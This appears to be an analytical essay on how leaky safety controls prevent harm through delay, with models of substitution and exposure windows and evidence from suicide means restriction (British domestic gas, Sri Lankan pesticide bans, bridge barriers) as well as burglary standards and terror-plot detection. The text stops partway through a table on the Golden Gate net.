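# The safety value of delay from leaky controls

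## How a barrier that only delays can still prevent harm

A leaky control is a barrier that some people get past, or that anyone determined enough eventually gets past. Most safety measures are leaky, including door locks, waiting periods for buying guns, limits on the sale of poisons, airport screening, export controls on nuclear equipment and advanced computer chips, and safeguards against AI models helping with serious harm. These measures are more likely to delay harm than to block it, so their value depends on what happens during the delay.

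Some official standards rate barriers by how long they delay an intruder. Burglar-resistant doors in Europe fall into six classes, and a door of the highest class withstands electric power tools for 20 minutes, according to Austrian Standards' *Burglar-resistant security systems protecting against unbidden guests*. The DoD Lock Program's *GSA Approved Security Vault Doors* describes doors approved for US government use that resist forced entry for 10 man-minutes and surreptitious entry for 20 man-hours. Buyers of such doors expect a guard to arrive or the burglar to give up before the door fails.

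### The objection that people will find another way

The usual case against leaky controls is that determined people will get what they want regardless. Conner, Azrael and Miller (2022), in *Perceptions of Firearm Accessibility and Suicide Among US Adults*, measured how common this view is about restricting access to guns. They told adults in US households with guns that about 2,000 people a month die by suicide using a firearm, and asked what percentage of them would have found another way had no firearm been accessible. Of the 3,925 who answered, 36% said all of them, implying that they thought removing access would have saved nobody. Among gun owners the figure was 41%. In an earlier study that Conner and colleagues cite, 46% of emergency department clinicians thought most of these people would have found another way, and 9% thought no lives would have been saved.

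The objection predicts that blocked harm will reappear. Researchers call this substitution when the harm reappears through a different method, and displacement when it reappears at another place or time or against another target. But crime can also fall at nearby places or times that the measure did not target, which CREST's *The unintended consequences of crime prevention measures* calls diffusion of benefit.

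"They will find another way" runs together two claims, that people will carry on and that what they do instead will be just as harmful. A small formula pulls them apart:

harm averted = b(1 − s·r)

Here b is the share of harmful attempts that the control blocks, s is the share of blocked people who switch to another route, and r is the harm of that route relative to the original. Suppose 100 attempts would each have done one unit of harm, with b = 0.8 and s = r = 0.5. The control blocks 80 of them. Forty of the blocked people switch to another route, which does half the harm, so they cause 20 units. The 20 unblocked attempts cause another 20. The total is 40 units instead of 100, so the control prevents 60% of the harm.

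The objection is fully right only when s·r equals 1. If every blocked person carries on (s = 1) but the alternative is half as harmful (r = 0.5), the same control still averts 40% of the harm. In suicide prevention, r depends mostly on lethality, and *Controlling Access to Suicide Means* gives this reply to what it calls the substitution hypothesis: even where people switch methods, more of them survive if the remaining methods are less lethal. *Suicide in Sri Lanka 1975–2012* includes the person's intent as a factor, alongside the lethality of the restricted method and of the alternative. If the substitute is harmful enough that s·r exceeds 1, blocking increases total harm.

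The value of s probably isn't constant. A weak barrier stops the least committed people, few of whom will look for another route. A stronger barrier also stops more determined people, who are more likely to look for one. So a value of s taken from a mild restriction will tend to make a strict one look more effective than it is.

### Four routes from delay to prevention

The formula does not explain why a blocked person would stop trying. Delay can prevent harm in four ways: the person loses the intention, the person gives up before finishing the work needed, someone detects the attempt, or a defence is in place before the attempt succeeds.

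Fading intention matters most for suicide. Suicidal crises are usually short, as *Controlling Access to Suicide Means* puts it, so a restriction may delay an attempt until the period of high risk has passed. In the simplest model the intention fades at a constant rate λ, and the share of people still intent after a delay D is

exp(−λD)

If intent has a half-life of two days, λ is about 0.35 a day, and a three-day wait leaves about 35% of people still intent. Doubling the wait to six days leaves about 12%. The first three days remove 65 percentage points of the risk and the next three only 23, although the second three days burden everyone else who has to wait just as much.

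The constant rate is the weak point of this model, because real populations are mixed. Suppose that half the people have an intention with a half-life of one day and the other half never waver. A three-day wait then leaves 56% still intent, and a month's wait leaves 50%. After the first week or so, a longer wait burdens people more and prevents almost no additional harm. The model also assumes that a faded intention never returns. *Controlling Access to Suicide Means* states that a crisis survived with help will not be repeated, but the argument doesn't need so strong a claim, and no one should assume it. If a fifth of those whose intention faded later came back to it, with the same outcome, the three-day wait would avert about 52% of the harm instead of 65%, which is still a large reduction for a measure that anyone can wait out.

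Persistence is how long a person or group keeps trying before giving up. It differs from intention, since a burglar who gives up on a window may still want what is behind it as much as ever. The Netherlands has run something close to a clean test of delay. Staatsblad's *Besluit van 22 september 1998, houdende wijziging van het Bouwbesluit* (1998), a decree in the official gazette, requires the reachable doors and windows of new homes to hold out for at least three minutes against an opportunist burglar with ordinary tools. The government chose this standard partly because it added almost no net cost, while a higher one would have cost several times as much.

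Vollaard and van Ours (2011), in *Does Regulation of Built-in Security Reduce Crime*, compared homes completed before and after the rule took hold, using a national crime survey with 9,784 respondents in homes built between 1993 and 2005. In the older group, 2.15% of households had suffered a completed burglary in the previous two years. With household, home and neighbourhood characteristics held constant, the rule lowered that by 0.56 percentage points, a fall of 26%. Completed and attempted burglaries combined fell by only 0.29 points, with a standard error of 0.40, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change. Burglars apparently tried about as often but failed more often. In city centres and suburbs, newer homes had more attempts than older ones. Vollaard and van Ours infer that many burglars could not tell that a home had the new fittings until they tried to break in.

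A slower attempt also gives other people more time to notice it. In *Terror Queues* (2010), Edward Kaplan, an operations researcher at Yale, models terrorist plots that each end in either an attack or detection by an undercover agent, whichever comes first. His worked example has 100 new plots a year, an average of one year from conception to attack, and 30 agents, of whom about half are busy at any moment with plots they have already found. For each undetected plot, the rate of detection by the free agents is 1.5 per year and the rate of attack is 1 per year. Agents therefore detect 1.5/(1.5 + 1), or 60%, of plots, and the other 40 plots a year end in attacks.

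A leaky control might stop no plots but double the average preparation time to two years, for example by making an ingredient hard to get. If the same number of agents stayed free, they would detect 75% of plots before an attack. But the extra detections keep more agents busy, and solving the steady-state version of Kaplan's equations with his other settings unchanged gives about 71%. Attacks fall from 40 a year to 29. The number of undetected plots in progress rises from 40 to about 58 because each one lasts longer, so an agency that judged the control by counting live plots would think the control had made things worse.

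Real terror plots seem to last long enough for investigators to interrupt them. In *Estimating the Duration of Jihadi Terror Plots in the United States*, Kaplan (2012) used court records and press reports to identify 35 plots that ended between September 2001 and June 2011. Arrests ended 28 of them, and the other 7 reached an attempted or actual attack. Among the 30 plots whose beginnings he could date at least roughly, the mean duration was about 270 days, and he estimated that 95% of plots last between 33 and 750 days. The four-in-five arrest rate may be a poor measure of harm prevented, partly because the data omit plots that fizzled out. It is also hard to know how far some plotters would have got if nobody had been watching, as with the group that planned to attack the Fort Dix army base, where a cooperating witness accompanied one of the plotters when he scouted the target. Nuclear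 safeguards also depend on having enough time for detection, because inspectors try to notice that material has been diverted before a state can turn it into a weapon.

The last route needs no change in the people attempting harm, and no one has to catch them. It works on the exposure window, the period between a danger becoming available and a defence against it being in place. If the danger carries a constant yearly risk h until a defence arrives on a fixed date, a delay of D years removes D years of exposure:

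harm averted = h·D

With a 2% yearly risk of some disaster, a control that holds the danger back for six months averts one percentage point of risk. (This holds for small risks and for delays no longer than the window itself.)

This benefit depends on the defence arriving on a fixed date. If work on the defence starts only when the danger appears, the defence is also delayed by D, so the window is just as long and the delay only postpones the harm. If each month of delay sets the defence back by half a month, half the benefit is lost. Helen Toner's idea of an adaptation buffer, the time between an AI capability appearing at the frontier and becoming widely available, applies the same reasoning.

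COVID-19 shows the fixed-date case on a national scale. Measured by who eventually caught the virus, Americans' efforts to avoid it were about as leaky as a control can be, since an estimated 94% of them had been infected by late 2022. But they were infected late. Atkeson and Kissler (2024), in *The Impact of Vaccines and Behavior on US Cumulative Deaths from COVID-19*, found from blood surveys that well under 20% of the population had been infected by January 2021, just as vaccines were arriving, and that about 68% were vaccinated before their first infection. They then ran an epidemic model with parts of the response switched off:

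| Scenario | US deaths, February 2020 to February 2024 |
|---|---|
| Cautious behaviour and vaccines | 1,180,000 |
| Cautious behaviour, no vaccines | 1,979,000 |
| Vaccines, no cautious behaviour | 3,345,000 |

The difference between the top two rows is the estimated number of lives saved, close to 800,000. Without vaccines, caution would have postponed infections, but nearly everyone would still have caught the virus unprotected. Vaccines would have come too late for most people if caution had not delayed their infections.

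Atkeson and Kissler do not claim that about two million lives were saved, as the bottom row would suggest. In that scenario deaths peak at over 60,000 a day, and people would surely have started avoiding one another long before then, whatever their governments did. Any leaky control should be compared with what would have happened without it, which is seldom the same as nobody doing anything. Their model also includes a benefit of delay that the h·D formula leaves out. COVID-19 was substantially more dangerous in 2020 than in 2021, so even an unvaccinated person benefited from catching it later.

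In all of these models, D has to be the net delay, which is how long the control postpones the harm, rather than the gross delay, which is the time the control formally adds. If a buyer stockpiles a year's supply before a two-year ban, the gross delay is two years but the net delay is one.

### What a study has to measure

After a restriction, the easiest thing to count is the harm it targeted. Studies usually report the result as an incidence rate ratio, which is the rate of an event after a measure divided by the rate before it. A ratio of 0.77 means a fall of 23%. Steeg, Ledden and colleagues (2025) summarise 20 systematic reviews in *Effectiveness of suicide means restriction*. One review, which they rated as high quality, pooled studies of restrictions at bridges and similar sites and found a ratio of 0.09 for suicide deaths (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.27). This is a fall of 91%,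 with an interval of 73% to 97%.

A ratio like that is good evidence about b, the share blocked, but on its own it gives no information about s or r. With b = 0.91, the ratio would be 0.09 whether the harm averted was 91%, because nobody went elsewhere, or zero, because everybody did and the result was equally lethal. The overview therefore also collected overall suicide rates, suicides at nearby sites and suicides by other methods. Of the 20 reviews, 14 looked for displacement or substitution. Steeg and colleagues rated 12 of the 20 as critically low in quality, often because no protocol had been registered in advance, so the favourable reviews are weaker support than their number suggests.

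Total harm matters most, but it may not show whether a restriction worked. If the restricted method accounts for 5% of deaths, preventing all of them with no substitution lowers the total by only 5%, and ordinary yearly variation can hide a change that small. Counting deaths from each alternative method separately helps, because a rise in one of them may be visible when a change in the total is not.

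Rates also change for reasons unrelated to the law under study, and a before-and-after ratio includes those changes in the law's apparent effect. A difference-in-differences study compares the change where a law was adopted with the change where it was not. Suppose deaths fall from 10 to 7 per 100,000 in a state that adopts a restriction, and from 10 to 9 in a similar state that does not. The first state's incidence rate ratio is 0.70, but the fall in the second state suggests that the first state's rate would have dropped by 1 anyway. The estimated effect is therefore a fall of 3 minus 1, or 2 per 100,000. The method assumes that rates in the two states would have moved in parallel without the law. Researchers can't observe that directly, but they can check whether the rates moved in parallel before the law was adopted.

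Displacement can bias a difference-in-differences study. Suppose a law prevents no deaths but pushes 1 death per 100,000 across the border into a comparison state of equal size. The rate falls by 1 in the state with the law and rises by 1 in the comparison state, so the study shows a fall of 2 even though total deaths have not changed. Comparison areas therefore need to be far enough away that blocked harm is unlikely to move there, and researchers still need to count the harm in neighboring areas.

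Vollaard and van Ours checked whether burglars moved on to older homes nearby. Among 57,422 survey respondents living in homes built before the change, burglary was on average no more common where protected new homes made up a larger share of the neighbourhood or municipality. They also found no significant rise in bicycle theft or theft from cars near the new homes. As a placebo test, they looked at vandalism, which better window frames should not affect. A drop would have suggested that something other than the frames was making new neighbourhoods safer, but they found none.

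These displacement checks are weaker evidence than the main result. Over twelve months, bicycle theft rose by an estimated 0.33 percentage points and theft from cars by 0.28, while burglary fell by 0.23. The margins of error are wide enough that there may have been no displacement, or that either kind of theft may have risen by more than burglary fell. If burglars did switch, r could still justify the policy, since losing a bicycle is usually a smaller harm than having one's home broken into.

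A control may be more likely to displace crime when offenders can tell which targets have it. Vollaard and van Ours describe two studies of a radio transmitter that helps police find stolen cars. In one, thieves could not tell which cars had the transmitter, and owners of cars without it benefited too. In the other, in Mexico, only Ford sold cars with the transmitter, and it advertised which models had it. Thefts of those models fell, but thefts of unprotected cars rose.

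Later harm among the people a barrier stopped is the hardest thing to measure. A study that ends a year after a restriction begins will count someone who dies in the second year as a life saved. Totals over a longer period help, but so much else changes over a decade that a slow return of the harm is hard to detect. It is better to follow the people the barrier stopped, ideally alongside similar people who met no barrier. How long to follow them depends on how long they are likely to keep trying. A burglar who is going to try another house will probably do it the same night, while a government that cannot buy a component this year may still be working on a substitute ten years later.

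## Removing a common method nationwide: domestic gas in Britain and pesticides in Sri Lanka

In 1958, 5,298 people in England and Wales died by suicide, 2,637 of them using domestic gas. By 1977 the total had fallen to 3,944, with eight deaths from gas. Lester's *Controlling Crime Facilitators* takes these counts from the criminologists Ronald Clarke and Pat Mayhew. Between those years, household gas lost almost all of its carbon monoxide, while most other methods stayed as available as before. The fall in the total therefore suggests that some people who could no longer use gas did not turn to another method.

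### Britain's gas supply

Nobody changed the gas to prevent suicide. When the government nationalised the industry in 1948, gasworks still made all their gas from coal, which left a good deal of carbon monoxide in it. In the early 1950s a new process allowed the industry to make gas from oil, and oil-based gas grew from about 7% of domestic supplies in 1955 to 64% in 1969 (Wells, *Suicide and Deliberate Self-Harm*, 1981). Natural gas, which contains virtually no carbon monoxide, began to arrive in 1958 and made up 69% of supplies by 1971 (Wells, 1981).

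The gas industry's timetable had nothing to do with the suicide rate, which was lucky for researchers. Governments tend to restrict a method when deaths from it are unusually high, and an unusually high rate often falls by itself. They also tend to try several remedies at once, which makes it hard to attribute a fall in deaths to any one of them.

From 1963 to 1970 the suicide rate in England and Wales fell every year, from 121 per million people to 80, a drop of about a third. Wells calculates that about 6,700 more people would have died over those years had the rate stayed where it was in 1963. The fall reached both sexes and all ages, though it was much smaller among people under 25. These rates per 100,000 come from the psychiatrist Brian Barraclough, who published them in 1974:

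| Age | Men, 1963 | Men, 1970 | Change | Women, 1963 | Women, 1970 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15–24 | 6.9 | 6.0 | −13% | 3.1 | 2.6 | −16% |
| 25–44 | 14 | 10 | −29% | 9.6 | 5.9 | −39% |
| 45–64 | 26 | 16 | −38% | 17 | 12 | −29% |
| 65–74 | 34 | 21 | −38% | 20 | 15 | −25% |
| 75 and over | 39 | 24 | −38% | 18 | 9.7 | −46% |
| All ages | 14 | 9.5 | −32% | 9.9 | 6.6 | −33% |

The argument that gas explains the fall comes largely from *The coal gas story. United Kingdom suicide rates, 1960-71* (Kreitman, 1976). Kreitman estimated how much carbon monoxide the average household's gas supply contained each year and compared that with the suicides. Suicide by gas fell in every age and sex group, in step with the carbon monoxide. The overall suicide rate levelled off in 1971, when there was little carbon monoxide left to remove. Wells points out that without the gas deaths, the suicide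 rate would have risen slightly between 1963 and 1970. Gas deaths with accidental or open verdicts did not show a matching rise, so a change in coroners' verdicts doesn't explain the fall.

Treatment for depression and support for people in distress also grew in Britain in the 1960s. Antidepressant prescriptions from family doctors rose from 2.4 million in 1963 to 5.8 million in 1970. The Samaritans, a charity that offers a confidential listening service, went from 12,000 new clients in 1964 to over 156,000 in 1972. One study of 15 pairs of towns found that suicide fell by 6% where the Samaritans had a branch and rose where they had none. Other researchers repeated the study nine years later with new comparison towns and found no difference. The suicide rate also stopped falling in the early 1970s, although the Samaritans kept growing for several more years.

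Better drugs and emergency care reached other countries too, but suicide rates rose in most of them. Wells cites a comparison of 18 European countries between 1961–63 and 1972–74. The rate rose in 15 and fell in the other three, by 3% in Scotland, 21% in Greece and 34% in England and Wales.

The change in domestic gas is therefore a very good explanation for most of the fall in suicides. But Kreitman also found that suicide by other methods had generally increased, markedly in some groups. If the people who died in those additional suicides would otherwise have used gas, their deaths must be subtracted from the benefit.

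### Why other methods rose

Kreitman and Platt, in *Suicide, unemployment, and domestic gas detoxification in Britain*, proposed a different cause, unemployment. Between 1955 and 1980, unemployment and suicide by means other than gas had a correlation of 0.88, where 1 would mean that they moved in perfect proportion. For 1964 to 1974 it was 0.70. On this view, suicide would have risen with unemployment in the 1960s, as it had before in Britain, and the total kept falling only because the gas changed.

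The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because unemployment was rising in the same years that the gas was losing its carbon monoxide. Suicides by other methods would have risen alongside unemployment even if all the additional people who died would otherwise have used gas. The late 1970s are more informative, because the change in the gas was nearly complete by then and could not have caused much further switching. Wells reports that suicide rates were rising again from about 1975, which fits a background trend. Kreitman and Platt themselves thought the link with unemployment was complex and probably largely indirect.

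*Method availability and the prevention of suicide* (Gunnell, Middleton and Frankel, 2000) examines suicides from 1950 to 1975 by age group, sex and method. Among women and younger men, a rise in drug overdose deaths offset part of the fall in gas deaths. Deaths by other methods did not rise immediately. Among older men, overdose deaths rose only slightly, even though doctors prescribed the relevant drugs to them more often than to younger men, so access to an alternative was evidently not enough to make them use it.

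Suicide by all methods other than gas also fell among older men. The change in the gas supply can't have caused that, so something else must also have been lowering their suicide rate, and the change in gas probably explains only part of the 38% fall among men over 45.

If removing the gas saved lives in England and Wales, it should have done so elsewhere. Scotland's overall suicide rate fell only a little, and the Dutch rate rose by almost a third. Clarke and Mayhew (1989) argued in *Crime as Opportunity* that suicide was already becoming more common in both countries, which hid the benefit. They treated a rise in other kinds of poisoning as a sign of substitution and a rise across all methods as coincidence, but they could not rule out substitution. Lester and a colleague analysed the same countries with regression and found evidence of substitution in the Netherlands but none in Scotland.

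*Association Between Means Restriction of Poison and Method-Specific Suicide Rates* (Lim, Buckley and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 62 studies from 26 countries, and the rates it collected allow a rough check. The last three columns below show changes in deaths per 100,000 people.

| Country and years | Gas as a share of suicides at the start | Gas | Other methods | All suicides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
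| Scotland, 1962–1975 | 46% | −4.0 | +3.1 | −0.9 |
| Netherlands, 1962–1973 | 21% | −1.4 | +3.4 | +2.1 |
| West Germany, 1963–1976 | 12% | −2.2 | +4.5 | +2.3 |
| United States, 1950–1970 | 6% | −0.7 | +0.9 | +0.2 |
| Belgium, 1968–72 to 1978–81 | 4% | −0.6 | +5.9 | +5.3 |

Even if everyone who would have died by gas had died by another method instead, this would explain only about a tenth of the rise in other methods in Belgium and two-fifths in the Netherlands. Deaths by other methods must therefore have been rising in both countries for other reasons, as Clarke and Mayhew argued. Scotland is harder to interpret because deaths by other methods rose by less than gas deaths fell, so the rise could be all substitution, all background trend or any mixture of the two.

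Steeg and colleagues note that suicide by gas fell in all 13 countries for which Lim and colleagues could calculate a ratio, while suicide by other methods rose in eight, fell in two and did not change in three. Lim and colleagues attribute the increases to historical trends, because larger falls in deaths from a restricted poison were not associated with larger rises in deaths by other methods. That explanation is reasonable for countries like Belgium but less convincing for England and Wales or Scotland, where gas accounted for two-fifths or more of suicides and substitution would have been much easier to detect.

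UK suicide rates later rose again, but not to their level before 1965, according to Means Matter's *Means Reduction Saves Lives*. If the new gas supply had only postponed deaths, and most of the people it protected in the 1960s had died by suicide a few years later, the national rate should have returned to that level. However, these are national figures, and nobody followed the individuals concerned.

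### Car exhausts and American gas

New emissions rules brought catalytic converters, which make car exhaust less toxic, into general use in England and Wales from 1993. *Changes in rates of suicide by car exhaust asphyxiation* (2001) examined national statistics for 1987 to 1998. Suicide by car exhaust fell in every age and sex group, mostly after 1993, and the suicide rate for all methods combined also fell. But the combined rate did not change among young men and young women, because deaths by hanging rose.

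The national figures look much better than that. Lim and colleagues report that exhaust deaths fell by 58% and all suicides by 8% between 1992 and 1998. Based on their rates, a rise in deaths by other methods offset about two-fifths of the fall in exhaust deaths. Anyone who looked only at the national total would have counted the measure as a success and missed the group for whom it did little or nothing.

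A rule for new cars leaves the old ones on the road, so the date of a law can be a poor guide to when it makes a method harder to use. Australia required catalytic converters on new cars from 1986, yet suicide by car exhaust was 36% higher there in 1995 than in 1985.

In the United States, suicide by domestic gas almost disappeared between 1950 and 1970, but it had been too rare for the decline to clearly affect the overall suicide rate. Lester found signs that some men, though apparently not women, had switched from gas to car exhaust. Car ownership was growing quickly at the time, so suicide by exhaust might have become more common among men anyway. Gunnell and colleagues conclude that the effect of removing a method depends on how many people use it and whether they have an alternative acceptable to them. By that reasoning, a measure that worked in one country may do little in another.

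### Sri Lanka's pesticide bans

In the mid-1990s Sri Lanka had one of the highest suicide rates in the world, about 47 per 100,000, and pesticides accounted for roughly 80% of the deaths. Many small farmers kept pesticides at home. The government banned the most toxic products in stages, starting in 1984. According to *Suicide in Sri Lanka 1975–2012*, suicide by poisoning fell from 42 per 100,000 in 1994–96 to 11 in 2010–12. Suicide by hanging rose from 3 per 100,000 in the mid-1970s to 8 in 2010–12, which offsets only a small part of that fall. The suicide rate among people aged 17 to 25 had started to decline in the early 1980s, before most of the bans, so the bans probably don't explain the whole decline.

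In 2008 the Sri Lankan government announced that it would phase out three more pesticides over three years because of their role in recent suicides. Knipe, Chang and colleagues (2017), in *Suicide prevention through means restriction*, used police records to track suicides over this period. Bans on two of the three pesticides were fully in force in 2011. Between then and 2015, the suicide rate fell from 18.3 to 14.3 per 100,000. The rate of pesticide suicides halved, from 8.5 to 4.2, while the rate for all other methods went from 9.9 to 10.1.

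Suicide by other methods had been declining before the bans, so the flat rate afterwards was a change for the worse and may mean that some people switched. Knipe and colleagues compared actual deaths with a projection of the 2001–2010 trend. In 2015 there were 937 fewer pesticide suicides than projected (95% confidence interval 574 to 1,389), but 394 more suicides by other methods (188 to 578), an excess of 23%. Total suicides were 495 lower than projected (191 to 828), a reduction of 14%.

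The effect built up slowly. Pesticide suicides were 10% below the trend in 2011, 28% below in 2012 and 51% below by 2015. Farmers and shops still had old stock, so a ban on imports took several years to cause a shortage.

The study has no comparison country, and its estimates depend on how the earlier trend is projected forward. When Knipe and colleagues based the trend on 2001–2007, before the phase-out began, overall suicides in 2015 were 26% below the projection. When they included data up to 2011, the figure was 13%. Falling unemployment may have helped, but it fell steadily throughout, so it cannot easily explain such a sharp drop specifically in pesticide deaths. Rice yields kept rising, so the bans do not seem to have hurt the main crop.

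### Fewer deaths without fewer attempts

The number of deaths from self-poisoning is the number of attempts multiplied by the case fatality, which is the share of attempts that end in death. A ban can lower the case fatality without reducing the number of attempts. Most self-poisoning in Asia is impulsive, as Knipe and colleagues note, so it matters a great deal which poisons are already in the house.

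Hospital data from Sri Lanka fit this account. *Suicide in Sri Lanka 1975–2012* covers admissions from 2004 to 2010, when regulators were making one widely used product less toxic and the phase-out was under way. The admission rate for all kinds of poisoning rose by 41% among men and 56% among women, while deaths per 100 pesticide admissions fell from 9.7 to 4.6 among men and from 4.1 to 2.0 among women.

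Better hospital care could have produced a similar fall, but it would probably also have helped people who had taken other poisons, and their case fatality stayed about the same. Admissions are only a rough guide to attempts, since they include accidents and leave out anyone who died before reaching a hospital. Even so, it would be hard to argue from these figures that the restrictions worked by deterring people. The restrictions leaked almost completely, since people went on taking pesticides, but more of them survived and had time for the crisis to pass.

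Farmers still needed to control pests, so they switched from the banned products to others, which then accounted for more of the suicides. *Emerging pesticides responsible for suicide in rural Sri Lanka* (Weerasinghe, Pearson and colleagues, 2020) covers 337 suicides between 2011 and 2016 in a farming area with more than 250,000 residents. Pesticides accounted for 193 of them, and the researchers could identify the product in 105. Two insecticides were involved in 59 of those 105 deaths (56%), compared with 7% of pesticide suicides in an earlier hospital study from 2002 to 2008. Two of the three products phased out in 2008 were not identified in any death. The exact shares are uncertain because the product was unknown in 46% of the pesticide suicides, but there was clearly a switch.

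Substitutes are not always safer. In 2014 the government withdrew two more pesticides because of other health concerns. One had a lower case fatality rate than the insecticides that replaced it, and Weerasinghe and colleagues think suicide would have fallen faster if it had stayed on the market. In the blocking model, r was above 1 for anyone who would otherwise have used the withdrawn product. They credit Sri Lanka's long decline in suicide partly to regulators who kept tracking which products people were dying from and banned those too.

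### How much of the benefit substitution took back

The blocking model, harm averted = b(1 − s·r), puts a number on this for 2015. The old trend predicted about 1,840 pesticide suicides that year, and 937 of them did not happen, so b is about 0.51. People who switched to another pesticide and died are already in the pesticide count, which leaves only switching to other methods. Suppose that the bans caused all 394 of the additional deaths by other methods. Then s·r is 394/937, or 0.42, and

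harm averted = 0.51 × (1 − 0.42) ≈ 0.30

The bans would then have prevented about 30% of the expected pesticide deaths, or roughly 540 in one year. Knipe and colleagues modelled all suicides together and got a slightly lower figure, 495. If suicides by other methods rose for unrelated reasons, s·r is zero and the bans would have prevented 937 deaths.

National totals give only the product of s and r. A product of 0.42 could mean that 42% of blocked people switched to something just as deadly, or that all of them switched to something 42% as deadly. The difference matters to policymakers because making the alternatives safer would help nearly everyone only in the second case.

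The British counts give a similar result. Between 1958 and 1977, gas deaths fell by 2,629 and deaths by other methods rose by 1,275, so s·r is 0.48 if the new gas supply caused the whole rise. The agreement with Sri Lanka shows little, because background trends may have raised or lowered either country's figure. The same calculation for the Netherlands gives 2.5, mostly because of the rising Dutch trend. Still, substitution would have to have been about twice as large in both Britain and Sri Lanka to cancel the benefit.

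### The quality of the reviews

In a December 2025 overview of reviews in *BMJ Mental Health*, Steeg and colleagues conclude that bans on highly hazardous pesticides reduced suicide rates. The 20 reviews they examined drew on 179 separate studies from 32 countries. All the evidence from low- or middle-income countries concerned pesticides. They did not pool the results into a single estimate because many of the reviews included the same studies, which pooling would have counted several times.

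Six reviews covered domestic gas, car exhaust and charcoal, with 37 studies between them. Steeg and colleagues rated three of the reviews critically low in quality, two moderate, and one, by Lim and colleagues, moderate to high. They relied mainly on the Lim review, which contained 25 of the 37 studies. Overlap between the reviews was modest, with a score of 5%. That corresponds to about nine repeat appearances, compared with 185 if all six reviews had included every study.

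That score measures how often the same study appears in different reviews, but it does not detect different studies of the same event. Lim and colleagues list five studies of the gas change in England and Wales and one of Birmingham alone. Six studies of one country's gas supply are much weaker evidence than studies of six countries would be.

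## Barriers at single sites: bridges and the Golden Gate net

A barrier on one bridge leaves other bridges, cliffs and tall buildings accessible. When Britain's domestic gas lost its carbon monoxide, people who still wanted to die had to find another method. Someone stopped by a bridge barrier needs only another place, so displacement should be easier than in almost any other case.

The Ellington Bridge in Washington, DC, got a fence in 1986, while the nearby Taft Bridge had none. According to the review *Interventions to reduce suicides at suicide hotspots*, suicides from the Ellington fell from 3.7 a year to 0.2, while those from the Taft rose from 1.7 to 2.0. Even if the fence caused all of the increase at the Taft, that increase offset less than a tenth of the reduction at the Ellington. However, these numbers are very small, and one pair of bridges provides only limited evidence.

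### Looking for the missing deaths elsewhere

Too, Shin and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of interventions at frequently used suicide locations on occurrence of suicides*, found 17 studies that also counted deaths at other sites. Eleven concerned bridges, and all came from high-income countries. Physical restrictions used without any other measure gave these pooled results:

| Where the suicides occurred | Incidence rate ratio | 95% confidence interval |
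|---|---|---|
| Protected site | 0.09 | 0.04–0.21 |
| Nearby sites of the same type | 0.99 | 0.72–1.38 |
| Other sites of the same type | 0.99 | 0.76–1.29 |
| Other sites of a different or unspecified type | 1.19 | 0.90–1.58 |
| All sites, same method | 0.77 | 0.65–0.92 |

The fall at the protected sites may be somewhat smaller than 91%. Too and colleagues found signs of publication bias in that result, and the four studies that adjusted for population size gave a ratio of 0.18, a fall of 82%. With either figure, b, the share of attempts blocked, is very high.

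Too and colleagues conclude that suicides at other sites did not change and that the displacement argument is probably false, which is somewhat firmer than their intervals support. Before the restrictions, the protected sites averaged 4.9 suicides a year, so a 91% fall removes about 4.5. The sites of a different or unspecified type averaged 12.2 a year between them, and a ratio of 1.19 would add 2.3, about half the reduction at the protected sites. At the top of the interval, 1.58, the increase would be 7.1, more than cancelling the benefit, while at the bottom there would be 1.2 fewer deaths. This is rough arithmetic, because different studies contributed to each average, but it shows how much displacement is compatible with a result that is not statistically significant.

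The ratio for the method across all sites is better evidence, because it counts people who moved to another site and used the same method there. Deaths by this method averaged 21 a year before the restrictions, so a ratio of 0.77 means 4.8 fewer deaths a year, about the same as the drop at the protected sites. At the least favourable end of the interval, there are still 1.7 fewer a year. Some displacement is therefore quite possible, but it probably did not cancel the benefit.

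Switching to a different method is harder to rule out. Six studies gave a ratio of 1.04 for suicides by other methods (0.90 to 1.22), and the ratio for all suicides was 0.97 (0.83 to 1.14). Jumping accounts for only about 5% of suicides in some of these places, so even if every one of those deaths were prevented, the drop in all suicides would be too small to detect with an interval this wide.

The same research group had earlier found displacement. In *The effectiveness of structural interventions at suicide hotspots* (2013), Pirkis, Spittal and colleagues pooled nine studies and estimated that jumping suicides fell by 86% at the protected sites and rose by 44% at other sites in the same cities (95% confidence interval 15% to 81%). In the studies that counted both, deaths fell by about 2.9 a year at the protected sites and rose by 0.8 at the others. Displacement offset a little over a quarter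 of the benefit, and jumping suicides in those cities still fell by 28% overall.

Too and colleagues attribute the earlier result mainly to one study of a viaduct in Toronto. When its researchers later added more years of data from after the barrier went up, including periods of heavy and light media coverage of the site, they no longer found an increase elsewhere. A study that stops too early can evidently exaggerate displacement as well as miss it.

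Before Melbourne's West Gate Bridge got a barrier, 41% of jumping suicides in the Australian state of Victoria happened there. In *Structural intervention at one bridge decreases the overall jumping suicide rate*, Dwyer, Spittal and colleagues (2023) found no jumping suicides there afterwards. They estimated that jumping suicides across the state were 65% lower than expected and that those at other bridges had fallen by 69%.

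The 65% figure depends heavily on the expected number of suicides, which came from a model that allowed for population growth and a time trend. The raw counts are much less impressive. Suicides at places other than bridges rose from 93 in the 110 months before the work began to 143 in the 105 months after it ended. Jumping fell from 4.6% of all suicides to 3.6%, a drop of about a fifth. If the upward trend would have levelled off without the barrier, 65% is too high. The barrier clearly ended suicides at the bridge, but its effect on the rest of the state is much less certain.

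Well-known sites draw people from a distance, often past closer places, which may help explain why people do not simply go to the next bridge. People who died at the West Gate Bridge had lived a median of 14.9 km away, compared with 3.1 km for Victoria's other bridges, and people did not start travelling further to other places after the barrier went up. Too and colleagues suggest that some people choose a site for its reputation or for what it means to them, and may not think of the alternatives at all. For them, the ease of going elsewhere matters less than the objection assumes.

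### The Golden Gate net

No bridge was better known for suicides than the Golden Gate. More than 2,000 people have died by suicide there since it opened in 1937, according to Branch's *Suicides were frequent at the Golden Gate Bridge. Not anymore*. The California Highway Patrol recommended higher railings in 1939, but the bridge had no continuous barrier until January 2024, when workers finished a steel net below the walkways on both sides. The net cost about $224 million, according to the Golden Gate Bridge District's *Suicide Deterrent Net*. Opponents had argued that it would do little for San Francisco's overall suicide rate and that mental health services needed the money more.

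*Change in suicides during and after the installation of barriers* (Shin, Pirkis and colleagues, 2025) uses the District's monthly reports to compare the periods before, during and after installation. The last row of this table adds the 2025 totals that Branch reported. An intervention here means that staff, police or a passer-by stopped someone who seemed about to jump.

| Period | Suicides per month | Interventions per month |
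|---|---|---|
| January 2000 to July 2018, before installation | 2.48 | 8.2 |
| August 2018 to December 2023, during installation | 1.83 | 14.4 |
| 2024 | 0.67 | 11.0 |
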